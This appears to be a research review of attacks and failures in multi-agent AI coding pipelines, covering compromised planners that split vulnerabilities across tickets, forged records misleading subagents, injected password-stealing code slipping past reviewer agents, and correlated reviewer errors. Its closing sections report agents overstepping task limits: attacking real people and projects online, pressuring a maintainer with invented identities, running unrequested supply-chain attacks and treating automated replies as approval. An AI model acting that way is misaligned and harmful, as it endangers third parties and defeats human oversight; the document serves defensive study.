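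Even the best results probably overstate the protection, because the rules closely match the 12 harmful behaviours in the test. The rules might not stop a behaviour the researchers hadn't thought of, and they could prevent useful work. One rule requires software to process private information locally and never send it elsewhere. Taken literally, this would forbid the export feature, which has to send users their own records.

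The defence also relies on compromised agents to obey it. These agents had both a harmful instruction and safety rules, and their model could follow the rules instead of the instruction. An attacker who knew about the defence could write the harmful instruction to override it. Safety rules can reduce the harm from a poorly prepared attack, but a compromised agent keeps all its authority.

### Planners that assign the work

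No one appears to have directly replicated Wang and colleagues' experiment using the models and coding tools of 2026. Researchers still use the older frameworks for other purposes. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026), for example, includes ChatDev and MetaGPT in a study of security flaws that arise during ordinary repairs. Several recent studies do, however, test whether the low risk from design agents carries over to a modern planner.

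A modern planner often has more control than those design agents had. In the frameworks with a fixed order of stages, they mostly produced plans and documents for later agents. *Agent Team Work Zone* (2026) describes how the lead in a Claude Code team assigns tasks from a shared list and combines the results. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), the other agents run with the lead's permission mode. A compromised lead can therefore influence what each agent does, what it knows about the wider goal and whether its work goes into the final result.

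A compromised planner is dangerous because it controls the tasks and can divide a harmful change into parts that look harmless. *MOSAIC-Bench* (Steinberg and Gal, 2026) tested this kind of attack with an attacker who writes the tickets that coding agents work from. The attacker is a person, such as a malicious employee, but a compromised planner would have the same opportunity. Each of the 199 test cases spread one vulnerability over three ordinary-looking tickets for a web application. The coding agent normally received each ticket in a new session, with no memory of the earlier ones.

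When Steinberg and Gal split a change into several requests, nine coding agents, running models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, produced an exploitable application in 53% to 86% of cases, with only two refusals in the whole test. When they gave four of the same agents the full change as a single request, the share of vulnerable results fell to between 0% and 20%. The Claude models usually refused, while OpenAI's models usually wrote a safer version. Splitting the work mostly avoided both reactions.

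The measurement is stronger evidence than a model's judgement of the code, because in each case a program attacked the running application and recorded whether the attack succeeded. The researchers repeated 100 of the successful attacks by hand and confirmed all of them.

Steinberg and Gal say that letting the coder remember all three tickets closed about half the gap between split and single requests. Their results for the four agents that received both kinds of request imply that it closed only about 4% to 35%. Lack of memory is therefore part of the problem, but a coder that sees every ticket can still miss the tickets' combined effect.

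The success rates would be lower for an arbitrary malicious plan, because Steinberg and Gal started with about 400 candidates and kept only those that worked reliably and looked like plausible engineering work. A planner steered by a few sentences in an issue might not divide the work so carefully. Still, the experiment is a good reason not to treat planning as low risk. In the earlier study, the attacker's instruction described the harmful behaviour openly, which gave later agents something to recognise.

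A planner can also cause harm by ending the work too soon. In *Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) attacked a ten-agent pipeline that included a planner, a coder and a reviewer, running it with GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2.5. In one attack, false signals from the planner made the task appear complete, so the pipeline skipped the remaining steps. The attack succeeded in 81% to 86% of runs, depending on the model, and the pipeline recovered from fewer than 10% of the successful attacks.

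By comparison, instructions hidden in retrieved material succeeded in 61% to 72% of runs. Bappy and colleagues nevertheless call these instructions the most effective attack, which contradicts their own figures. Neither ranking is very reliable, because each attack had its own definition of success. The planning attack succeeded if the agents followed less than half of the plan, while hidden instructions had to pass through at least two hand-offs undetected. The experiment also measured whether the agents completed their tasks correctly, and it did not involve releasing software.

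An attack on the plan could still affect the export feature if the planner decides when the work is ready, because the planner could declare the job finished before the reviewer has seen the code. But if the harness requires the reviewer's approval before any merge, skipping the review only delays the feature. The damage therefore depends on whether the planner controls approval as well as the tasks.

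*HARP* (2026) studied how harm spreads between agents after one specialist agent is compromised. The harm grew as other agents reused that agent's output. Changing a risk score did more damage because later agents used the score to judge whether the request was legitimate. In a software pipeline, a compromised planner could have a similar effect by labeling a change as routine, without writing any code.

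### Subagents that others believe

A compromised subagent with little authority can still do damage if the agent above it acts on its advice. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian et al., 2026) tested orchestrators with four subagents each. One subagent had a risky goal, while the other three tried to serve the user. The test covered 16 combinations of eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, and three harnesses.

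When another subagent's evidence contradicted the risky advice, the orchestrator still acted on that advice in 72% of cases on average, with rates from 48% to 100% across combinations. This troubling result applies to a fairly small part of the experiment. Mao and colleagues recorded only 760 runs, out of 27,826 valid ones, in which the risky subagent kept its influence after a contradiction. Acting on the contradicted advice also did not always lead to harm. Kimi K3 in the OpenCode harness did so in 92% of cases but had the lowest score for final harm.

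The orchestrator's trust also depended on each subagent's displayed identity, which could include its model family. Swapping the family labels made the orchestrator nearly three times as likely to obtain the risky response. An attacker who can change a subagent's label may therefore gain influence without changing its model or permissions. The tasks were general computer work, such as freeing disk space, so the rates may differ for a planner and its coders.

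The damage also depends on which model a subagent runs, even when the attacker controls only a file that the subagent reads. In *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, Wang and Mannby (2026) put forged records in folders and asked Claude Code and Codex questions about the contents. In one test, Claude Opus 5 gave the forged answer in one of 180 runs when it read the files itself. When it had to rely on a subagent running the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, it gave the forged answer in 75 runs. It never gave the forged answer when the subagent also ran Opus 5.

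Codex showed the same pattern with a different forgery. GPT-5.6 Sol made no mistakes when it read the files itself, but it gave the forged answer in 44 of 180 runs when it relied on a weaker subagent, GPT-5.6 Terra. However, another type of forgery misled GPT-5.6 Sol in 172 of 180 runs even without a subagent.

The forged record lacked a provenance line that every genuine record had. Opus 5 noticed this in all 180 runs when it opened the file itself, but the report from Haiku, the weaker agent, mentioned it in only 96. Haiku's omissions explain only part of the problem, because Opus 5 still accepted the forgery in 21 of the 96 runs where Haiku reported the missing line. Opus 5 also made fewer tool calls when it delegated, which may mean that it checked less itself.

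Teams often use cheaper models for subagents, so this could affect a real pipeline. But the experiment tested question answering, and the attack failed when Wang and Mannby tried it in a code repository. They suggest that an agent can check a claim about code with a quick search. In the export pipeline, a weak subagent is probably a greater risk when it researches an outside file format than when it describes a function the planner can look up.

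## Does a reviewing agent stop harmful code?

A reviewing agent with a good enough model can stop harmful code that is easy to recognise. It is much less reliable when the harm looks like part of the task, or when an attacker has prepared the code to mislead it. Adding more reviewing agents also helps less than one might expect, because language models tend to miss the same things.

### Adding a tester and a reviewer

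*Analyzing Code Injection Attacks on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Development* (Bowers, Khapre and Kalita, 2025) measured how much protection each extra agent gives. It compared a coder working alone, a coder with a tester, and a coder with both a reviewer and a tester. The tester wrote its own tests and ran the code against them. In the largest team, the reviewer had to approve the code before the tester received it.

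The teams worked on HumanEval, a standard set of 164 short Python problems, each solved by writing a single function. The researchers ran every test three times with each of three models: OpenAI's small GPT-4.1-mini and two even smaller open models, Code Llama 7B and Mistral 7B.

The attacker in this experiment could alter the coder's output, and added a function meant to send stored passwords to an outside address. In one version of the attack, the attacker did this only once, after the coder's first attempt. In the other, the attacker did it every time the coder wrote something, which is close to what a compromised coder could do. The attack succeeded if the function was still in the program the team delivered.

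| Team | Attacker alters the code | Code Llama | Mistral | GPT-4.1-mini | Calls to GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coder | Once or every time | 100% | 100% | 100% | 164 |
| Coder and tester | Once | 24.4% | 27.4% | 92.5% | 350 |
| Coder and tester | Every time | 100% | 100% | 100% | 350 |
| Coder, reviewer and tester | Once | 19.7% | 21.5% | 1.4% | 847 |
| Coder, reviewer and tester | Every time | 95.7% | 95.1% | 6.7% | 1,153 |

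With GPT-4.1-mini, adding a reviewer cut the success rate of the repeated attack from 100% to 6.71%, or about 11 of the 164 programs. But the two open models' reviewers let about 95% of the attacks through.

As the reviewer, GPT-4.1-mini often objected to the harmful function, even though its instructions were only to judge whether the code was correct. Bowers and colleagues still consider 6.71% high. They had expected the reviewer to catch every instance, because the function was obviously malicious and the programs around it were very short.

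Adding a reviewer also raised the number of model calls for the 164 problems from 347 to 529 when there was no attack, but the team solved about the same share of them. Under the repeated attack, the number rose to 1,153, or about seven calls per problem, probably because each rejection sent the code back for another attempt. An attacker who cannot get code past a good reviewer may therefore still slow the pipeline down and raise its costs.

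### Why passing tests is weak evidence

The tester never stopped the repeated attack, whichever model it used. An ordinary test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the output with the expected one. A sound program P passes a set of n tests if

P(xᵢ) = yᵢ for every i from 1 to n.

Let P′ be a program that returns the same outputs as P but also sends a file to an outside address. P′ passes every test that P passes, because P′(xᵢ) = P(xᵢ) for every input. Writing more tests of the same kind doesn't help, since they check only the program's outputs.

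The attack had little effect on test results in the experiments by Bowers and colleagues. With GPT-4.1-mini, the coder and tester together solved 96% of the problems without an attack and 97% under the repeated attack. In the export feature, a test might confirm that the downloaded file contains the right records, but it would still pass if the code also sent a copy elsewhere. A test that monitored the program's network connections could catch the copy, but somebody would have to think of writing it.

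The tester appears to do better against a single injection, at least with the weaker models, but it did not recognise those attacks either. When the coder's first version failed its tests, the coder replaced it, which also removed the harmful function. This usually happened with Code Llama and Mistral, but GPT-4.1-mini usually passed at the first attempt, so the harmful function stayed in.

The success rate of a single injection was therefore close to the share of problems that each team could solve: 24% and 24% for Code Llama, 27% and 30% for Mistral, and 92% and 96% for GPT-4.1-mini. Bowers and colleagues write that a single injection succeeds only if the code fails the first round of testing, but their results show the opposite. Failed tests remove harmful code by accident less often when the coder is better, so a team with a strong modern coder should expect almost no such protection.

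### A reviewer that looks only for security problems

Bowers and colleagues then tried an agent told to look only for security issues in the finished program. They placed it after the coder and tester, with no general reviewer. With GPT-4.1-mini, the attack's success rate fell to 0%. The agent needed one extra call per problem, which would bring the total to about 514 calls, less than half as many as the team with the general reviewer used under repeated attack.

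Mistral's results are more surprising. It let 95% of the attacks through as a general reviewer but stopped all of them as a security agent. Since the model was the same, its instructions probably account for much of the difference. The code given to the security agent also included a call to the harmful function, which may have made the function easier to notice, although Bowers and colleagues describe the two tests as directly comparable. Even so, telling a reviewer to look for security problems takes very little effort and seems well worth doing. Code Llama, however, still let 63% of the attacks through as a security agent.

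Inputs written to mislead the security agent raised the attack success rate to 71.95% with GPT-4.1-mini. The 0% result therefore applies only when attackers don't try to mislead the agent, and a team can't rely on that result if attackers know an agent reviews its code.

*They'll Verify. They Just Won't Act* (Sidot, 2026), a preprint from a security vendor, reports that attacks compromised a five-agent pipeline in up to 55% of runs. Malwarebytes' *Ghostcommit attack hides malicious AI instructions in images* (2026) describes a demonstration in which researchers tricked AI assistants of the kind that review code. Like Comment and Control, this demonstration shows that an agent that inspects code is itself exposed to attack.

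It is hard to say how a current reviewer would perform in a real project. Larger models may well recognise more attacks, as Bowers and colleagues acknowledge. But a harmful function is much easier to hide among a real project's many files and thousands of lines than in the answer to a one-function exercise. A function that handles passwords is out of place in a program that sorts a list, whereas a reviewer checking the export feature expects to see code that reads customers' records and sends them somewhere.

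### An illustration: false alarms in 10,000 changes

A security agent is useful only if it also lets sound code through. With GPT-4.1-mini, the agent in the Bowers experiment correctly passed 99.19% of the clean programs, which leaves a false-alarm rate of 0.81%. Suppose a pipeline produces 10,000 clean changes and its security agent has the same rate:

10,000 × 0.0081 = 81 false alarms.

Harmful changes are presumably rare, so most alarms will be false even if the agent is very good. If the agent catches all ten harmful changes in a pipeline but also flags 81 sound ones, only 10 of its 91 alarms will be real. The people who investigate them may start to dismiss alarms without reading them closely.

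The rate is uncertain because it rests on about four mistakes in 492 judgements, so the true figure could easily be half or twice as large. The agent might also find more to object to in longer, more complicated changes. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026), a study of whether models can judge code against its requirements, found that they both reject correct code and accept faulty code. More elaborate instructions could make them criticise correct code more often, so a team can't assume that a longer list of warnings will produce a better reviewer.

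### An illustration: three reviewers who sometimes agree

An obvious response to an unreliable reviewer is to add more of them. Suppose three reviewers each miss 10% of harmful changes, and an objection from any one of them blocks the change. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three miss the same change is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%.

Now suppose that in 30% of cases the three always reach the same verdict, as if they were one reviewer, and that their mistakes are independent in the other 70%. The chance that all three miss a harmful change becomes

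0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.001 = 0.0307, or about 3.1%.

That is still better than the 10% that a single reviewer misses, but it is about 31 times worse than the result for independent reviewers. More generally, if each of n reviewers misses a share m of harmful changes and their verdicts coincide in a share c of cases, together they miss

c × m + (1 − c) × mⁿ.

Adding reviewers shrinks only the second term, so with these figures the combined miss rate can never fall below 3%. Three reviewers who each missed 5% would together miss about 1.5%, and three whose verdicts coincided in only 10% of cases would miss about 1.1%. Better or more varied reviewers would therefore help more than additional reviewers of the same kind.

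The rule for combining verdicts matters too. If the pipeline followed the majority, two mistaken approvals would let a harmful change through, and the miss rate would be about 5%. Letting any reviewer block a change is safer but produces more false alarms. Three independent reviewers, each with a false-alarm rate of 0.81%, would wrongly stop about 241 of 10,000 clean changes, compared with 81 for a single reviewer.

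The 30% in this illustration is an assumption. In practice, reviewers may reach the same verdict because they work from the same documents or because their models make the same mistakes.

### Reviewers who work from the same documents

Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, argue that reviewers with the same requirements and context are likely to share blind spots. In their notation, an evaluator E accepts a program P by checking it against written requirements R and a model M of the environment in which the program will run. (M is a set of assumptions about that environment, and has nothing to do with language models.) The evaluator might be a test suite, a reviewer or a formal proof, and acceptance means

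E(P, R, M) = pass.

But the requirements in R only approximate what people want, and the assumptions in M only approximate the real world. More reviewers may find more places where P breaks the requirements, though they provide no new evidence that R is what anyone intended or that M is accurate.

Krentsel and colleagues describe an agent that had to speed up a program for storing and retrieving data. The agent's version was six times faster and passed every correctness test, but it did not store the data. The benchmark used predictable values, so the program could regenerate them when asked. The written requirements did not say that the program must keep whatever its users give it, and the benchmark did not resemble real use. A reviewer who relied only on those requirements and the benchmark would have had no grounds for objecting.

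The same thing could happen with the export feature once the planner has turned the planted passage into a requirement. Ten honest reviewers could compare the code with the task and all find that it matches. They might even reject a version in which a more careful coder had omitted the outside address. Showing the reviewers the original issue wouldn't necessarily help, because it also contains the planted passage.

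Krentsel and colleagues recognise that this argument has limits. They expect reviewers that use different agents or tools to catch ordinary defects and some suspicious changes. Models also learn a good deal in training about what software shouldn't do, which is presumably why the general reviewer in the Bowers experiment objected to a function that stole passwords. The argument is strongest where the harm depends on something only the company knows, such as which outside addresses belong to its partners.

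Zietsman (2026), in *The Specification as Quality Gate*, tested the closely related idea that a reviewer without a specification can only check code against itself. In the first test, Claude reviewed five short functions with familiar programming mistakes, such as stopping a search one step too soon, and found every mistake in every run.

Zietsman then had four models review five functions that were wrong only under the rules of a particular industry, running each model five times on each function. Two of the functions show how much detection depends on what a model knows. One swapped the fuel reserves that jet and piston aircraft must carry. Gemini noticed this in all five runs, but Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Amazon Q never did, and Claude stated that the swapped values were the correct rule. The other function broke a rule about which medical codes may serve as a patient's main diagnosis,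 and all four models missed it every time.

These tests were small and used bugs that Zietsman had planted, and two of the four models were versions of Claude, so the tests show that shared blind spots exist but not how common they are. In an earlier test, the functions' descriptions had accidentally stated the industry rules, so Claude could find the mistakes by comparing the code with the description. Zietsman had to remove the rules before testing what Claude could find without them. If a company knows which rules its exports must follow, writing them down for the reviewer is probably more useful than adding a second reviewer that also lacks that knowledge.

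### Models that make the same mistakes

Using a different model for each reviewer should make their mistakes less alike. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested this with 150 errors planted in 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6, which included code, technical tutorials and presentation scripts. Two separate reviews by the same Claude model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%.

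This is a worthwhile gain for the same number of reviews, but variety may not be the only reason for it. The mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so GPT-5.4 may have been the better reviewer. A cheaper model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work. Even the mixed pair missed more than 40% of the errors, and nobody had designed those errors to escape notice.

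Song's records also have problems. The files for the Claude reviews contain no raw model output, and Song excluded one run because most of its findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the files. The advantage of mixing models is plausible, but someone other than Song needs to confirm its size.

Some developers nevertheless have one model review code that the same model wrote. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, 2025) reports that OpenAI's reviewer examines every internal pull request, and that the reviewer and the code generator are part of the same Codex model. More than 80% of developers' reactions were positive, which suggests the reviews are useful, but developers can't react to a problem the reviewer didn't mention. A post of the same title by Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) presents automated review as one of several layers of monitoring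 at OpenAI.

Studies of how models write code help explain why a second model often misses the first one's mistakes. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated a well-known 1986 experiment in which programmers working separately wrote programs to the same specification, but they used coding agents instead of human programmers. They ran 48 of the agents' programs on a million test cases. Two or more programs failed together in 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently.

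Many of the faulty programs contained the same mistake. The specification required the smallest circle that contains three points, but the programs calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger. Agents from several companies made this mistake, and it appeared in three programming languages. A reviewing model prone to the same mistake would probably miss it.

Changing the coding tool made only a modest difference. Among the pairs of programs that Ron and colleagues could compare, 65% of pairs from the same tool failed on exactly the same cases, compared with 55% of pairs from different tools.

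Ron and colleagues still found that running three programs together and accepting the majority's answer reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Much of this benefit came from programs that had no faults. Of the 11,844 groups of three that never failed, 10,296 must have included at least two fault-free programs, enough to form a correct majority every time.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, measured the lost benefit more directly by comparing the improvement from voting with the improvement that independent mistakes would have allowed, using 12 models and 224 programming problems. Groups of three or five programs achieved only 43% to 44% of the possible improvement. When one model had written all the programs in a group, the figure was below 30%.

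Better models may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to agree more often when they are wrong. In the earlier formula, newer models may reduce m, the share of harmful changes that each reviewer misses, but increase c, the share of cases in which their verdicts coincide. Having several reviewers could then help less, even though each one is better.

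The pattern also appears outside code. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a legal question incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, and a vote among 15 models was right less often than the best single model. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of models from three companies, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between people. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) found that pairs of AI reviewers of scientific papers made the same criticism of the same point 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for pairs of human reviewers.

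None of these studies measured how often reviewing agents miss the same attack, so they don't give a value of c for a software pipeline. Their results do make independent errors a poor assumption. They also suggest that adding a person to a group of reviewing agents may help more than adding another agent, if the person has time to read the code.

### How much can people still review?

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. They reached the target about ten months later. By then, the company attributed roughly 90% of its pull requests to AI.

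The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its level in early 2025, but the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times its level, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The median pull request also grew from 35 to 61 changed lines, so the amount of code per reviewer probably more than doubled.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
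| An automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |
| A human review with a written comment | About 39% | About 21% |

The company therefore replaced some human review with automated review. Nearly a third of pull requests had no human reviewer, and about four in five had no written comment from a human. The number of human approvals without comment roughly doubled, while the number of human reviews with comments stayed the same. This is what one would expect if reviewers had too much to read, although an approval without comment doesn't prove that the reviewer was careless, since sound code may need no comment.

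False alarms would add to this load. The company averaged about 7,000 pull requests a month over the whole period. A security agent with a false-alarm rate of 0.81% would wrongly stop about 57 of them a month, and more by the end of the period. That is manageable if someone has time to check them, but the work would fall to the same reviewers who were already commenting on a smaller share of the code.

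This company was unusually enthusiastic about AI tools and set no limit on how much its engineers could spend on them, so others may have changed more slowly. He and his colleagues also found no sign of a sudden fall in quality. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change declined slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature.

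That is reassuring about ordinary faults, which people tend to notice and repair, but it is much weaker evidence about deliberate harm. If the export feature gave users their own records and quietly sent a copy elsewhere, it would appear to work as expected, and nobody would see a reason to reverse the change.

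## Can the same harm arise with no attacker?

Yes, an agent can make an ordinary mistake that every later agent accepts, and the released software may then be as unsafe as if someone had attacked it. In security tests, agents have also done things, without being told to, that would count as attacks if a person did them. These cases are more alarming than the mistakes, but they arose in unusual conditions, while the evidence on mistakes comes from tasks closer to ordinary software work.

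### How far one agent's errors spread

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, measured how much one faulty agent lowers the quality of a group's work. They introduced errors in two ways. AutoTransform rewrites an agent's role description so that it keeps doing its job but makes mistakes that are hard to spot. AutoInject instead alters the agent's messages before the other agents receive them, by default putting errors into a fifth of the lines in every message. Each run had one faulty agent, and the others did not know about it.

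AutoInject models ordinary error better than AutoTransform does, because an agent under AutoTransform has instructions to hide its mistakes and so resembles a compromised agent. The researchers tested six systems, covering three kinds of structure, on coding, arithmetic puzzles, translation and judging texts.

| Structure | How the agents communicate | Systems | Average fall in score |
|---|---|---|---|
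| Linear | A → B → C | MetaGPT, Self-collaboration | 23.7 |
| Flat | A ↔ B ↔ C | Camel, SPP | 10.5 |
| Hierarchical | A → (B ↔ C) | MAD, AgentVerse | 5.5 |

The paper gives these falls as percentages, but they appear to be points on a 100-point scale. Its conclusion states larger falls for the hierarchical systems than its results show. The ranking is more dependable because it was the same for both models and both ways of introducing errors.

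Huang and colleagues think the hierarchical systems did best because an agent at the top saw several answers to the same question. In MAD, for example, two agents debate and a third judges, so one debater's error is easier to notice next to the other's answer. The export pipeline also has an agent at the top, but it is closer to the linear systems in this respect, because its planner gives each coder a different task and nobody ever sees two versions of the export code.

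The comparison is limited because each structure had only two systems, which also differed in other ways. Self-collaboration and SPP were also tested only on the coding task, where errors did the most damage. Coding scores fell by 22.6 on average, compared with 4.7 for translation. A small error can make a whole program fail but often leaves a translation usable.

Small, plausible errors did the most harm. Code that ran but did the wrong thing, such as a loop that started at 1 instead of 0, hurt the systems' performance more than broken syntax did. When the share of faulty lines in a message rose from 40% to 60%, three systems performed better, because the other agents noticed the errors and asked for corrections. In one Camel run, an obvious planted error led the agents to fix a real one nearby that they had missed.

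The agents also relied heavily on code comments. In one example, a system found a bug when the code had no comments, but accepted the same bug when a comment described it as fixed. All six systems were susceptible to this kind of mistake. This matters in a pipeline because coders routinely explain their changes to the reviewer, and a coder that has misunderstood the task will write a sincere but false explanation.

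Errors by the agent that hands out tasks did slightly more damage than errors by the agent that writes code. MetaGPT solved 22.0% of the coding problems with a faulty product manager and 26.8% with a faulty coder, a difference of about eight problems. Camel showed the same pattern. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, compromised design agents were usually less dangerous than compromised coders. But the attacker in that experiment needed a particular piece of harmful code to survive and work, while an ordinary planning error does damage if it makes the result wrong in any way.

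### What an inspecting agent recovered

Huang and colleagues then tried two defences. The Challenger is an addition to every agent's instructions that lets the agent question what it receives. The Inspector is an extra agent that intercepts every message to check and correct it. The table shows the share of coding problems that Self-collaboration solved.

| Defence | No errors | AutoTransform | AutoInject |
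|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2% | 43.3% | 40.9% |
| Challenger | 74.6% | 70.7% | 72.0% |
| Inspector | 76.4% | 74.4% | 67.7% |
| Both | 76.8% | 75.0% | 73.8% |

The share of the loss that a defence recovers is

(d − f) / (s − f),

where s is the score without errors, f is the score with errors and d is the score with both errors and the defence. The paper's main figure of 96.4% is for both defences together against AutoTransform: (75.0 − 43.3) / (76.2 − 43.3). On its own, the Inspector recovered about 95% of that loss but only 76% of the loss from AutoInject. The Challenger did better against AutoInject, at 88%, even though it added no agent.

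These are large gains, but the setting was favourable. The coding problems were the same 164 short exercises that Bowers and colleagues used, and an inspector that sees the whole problem can solve it again. A reviewer of one pull request in a large application usually can't, because whether the code is right depends on files and rules that the reviewer may not have read.

The models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, are also more than two years old. Current models make fewer mistakes and probably notice more of them, but the study gives little reason to expect the problem to disappear, since the average fall under AutoInject was 12.1 with GPT-3.5 and still 11.3 with the much stronger GPT-4o. In *ResMAS*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues have since worked on making groups of agents more resilient to failures. The Bun port is an example of the problem with a 2026 model. A temporary value from one stage survived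 the later stages and the full test suite.

### One wrong assumption in the export feature

Even if no attacker has planted anything, the planner in the earlier example could still wrongly tell the coder that the application already checks access. It might have relied on the project's documentation, which is right about the web pages, but the export will read the database directly, bypassing those checks. The planner's statement would be correct for almost any other feature.

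The coder writes a function that takes an account number and returns that account's records. It adds no check of its own, since one already exists according to the task and a second would look redundant. It then writes a test in which a user requests their own records and receives them, and the test passes. A test in which one user requests another's records would fail, but an agent that trusts the task description has no reason to write one.

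The reviewer receives the task, the code, the passing test and a comment from the coder saying that access is checked elsewhere. All four are consistent, so the reviewer approves the change. The integration agent sees the approval and merges the code. After the release, any user who supplies someone else's account number can download that person's records.

By the time of the merge, there seem to be several reasons to trust the pull request, but they all come from the planner's sentence. Krentsel and colleagues call this kind of mistake a hallucination, meaning that an agent works as if the requirements or the environment contained something they do not. Such a mistake gets through only if the evaluator E inherits the false assumption or has no check that would expose it. In the export feature, the coder's test and the reviewer both inherit the planner's false assumption.

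A rough calculation shows how much this can matter. If the planner makes a serious false assumption in a share e of tasks, and the coder, the tests and the reviewer catch shares d₁, d₂ and d₃ of those that reach them, the share that reaches the release is

e × (1 − d₁) × (1 − d₂) × (1 − d₃).

Suppose 2% of plans contain an error and each plan passes through three later stages. If each stage catches 70% of the errors that reach it, about 5 in every 10,000 tasks end in a faulty release. If the agents at each stage treat the plan as settled and catch only 10%, the number rises to about 146. These figures are invented, but they show that adding stages does little good if the agents in the later ones don't question the plan.

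An attacker who planted a false statement in the issue could produce the same code. Here, with no attacker, there is no suspicious text for a filter to find, and a record of the request's origin would lead back to the company's own documentation.

### A review round that removed a safeguard

In the export example, the reviewer fails to add a missing check. A reviewer can also cause a coder to remove an existing check, as happened in a test described in Contrast Security's *Too Many Cooks*. The company sells security products and reports a single instance from its own small pipeline, so the test shows that the failure is possible but not how common it is.

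Contrast asked a coder to build an administrative function that deletes database records. The first version worked, but anyone could call it. A panel of six reviewers pointed this out, and the coder added authentication and a check that the caller was an administrator. Five of the six were then satisfied.

The remaining reviewer's job was to confirm that the code did what the specification asked for and nothing more. The specification didn't mention authentication, so the reviewer marked the new check as a high-severity problem. The coder received the comments as a single list, with no guidance on which mattered most, and removed the check. The finished function was again open to anyone on the network.

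Every agent followed its instructions. Contrast Security blames the way the pipeline combined the reviews. It argues that security reviewers tend to lose such disagreements because they usually ask for more code, while a reviewer concerned with the product's scope usually wants less, so removing the disputed code is the easiest way to settle the objection. This is plausible, but one case can't establish a tendency.

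The export feature could easily fail in the same way. In the issue, the requester asks for a button and doesn't mention access checks. If a careful coder added a check despite the planner's assurance, a reviewer comparing the code with the task could call it unnecessary.

Contrast recommends that reviewers concerned with features should not be able to get a security control removed, and that a person should decide when reviewers still disagree after two or three rounds. It also suggests reviewing the specification before anyone writes code. In a separate test, four reviewing agents examined six specifications and found the flaws in all four that Contrast had made insecure. They also objected to the two that Contrast had considered secure, and at least one of these objections was correct. This is encouraging, but because the agents objected to all six, the test doesn't yet show that they can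 recognise a sound specification. For the export feature, such a review would be useful only if the agents checked the planner's statement against the code.

### Agents that acted outside their task

An agent can also do harm by pursuing its task in ways nobody authorised. The clearest cases come from tests of models' hacking ability in summer 2026. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, asked agents to break into a simulated network and find a protected piece of data. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations.

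Mythos 5, a restricted model from Anthropic, took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. About a fifth of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 went wrong. But the runs were not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used.

In the most serious case, an agent submitted malicious code to a public open-source project and used invented identities to pressure the maintainer into approving it, but the maintainer refused. The agent also tried to get other people's AI coding tools to run harmful code. No attacker was directing the agent, yet it had become an outside attacker in someone else's pipeline. AISI found no real-world harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

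AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block hacking. Some of the task instructions were also wrong, and led agents to believe that the task had no permitted solution. These errors explain only part of the behaviour, because agents also overstepped in some runs where they had everything they needed. According to OpenAI, the instructions listed the networks agents were allowed to attack and several systems they were not, but did not specify how they were allowed to use the open internet.

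Later work suggests that a clearer warning would not have been enough for Mythos 5. In October, AISI gave the model a summary of its work up to the attack and let it continue. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that the attack rate did not fall when researchers edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. When they asked the model whether continuing would cause harm, it often agreed that it would but continued anyway.

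In its own analysis, Anthropic replayed the incident from a particular point in the transcript. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of these replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. The 83% figure measures how often Mythos 5 went on to attack from that point, not how often it would reach that point. The large gap between models suggests that the choice of model matters a great deal.

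### Unrequested attacks in a simulation

AISI also tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release, in a simulation that touched no live systems and again with the cyber classifiers off. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that the model carried out a complete supply-chain attack on software outside the scope of the test in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did the same in 6.3% of runs, and GPT-5.5 never did. AISI then changed the wording of the task to limit its scope explicitly to the local systems on a list, but Astra still occasionally completed an attack on a simulated internet target.

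Astra often asked for permission first. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. This may matter more to a software team than the overall rate. Asking for permission makes an agent safer only if somebody with authority reads the request, and pipelines also contain automatic replies, such as the plan approvals that the harness issues in a Claude Code team.

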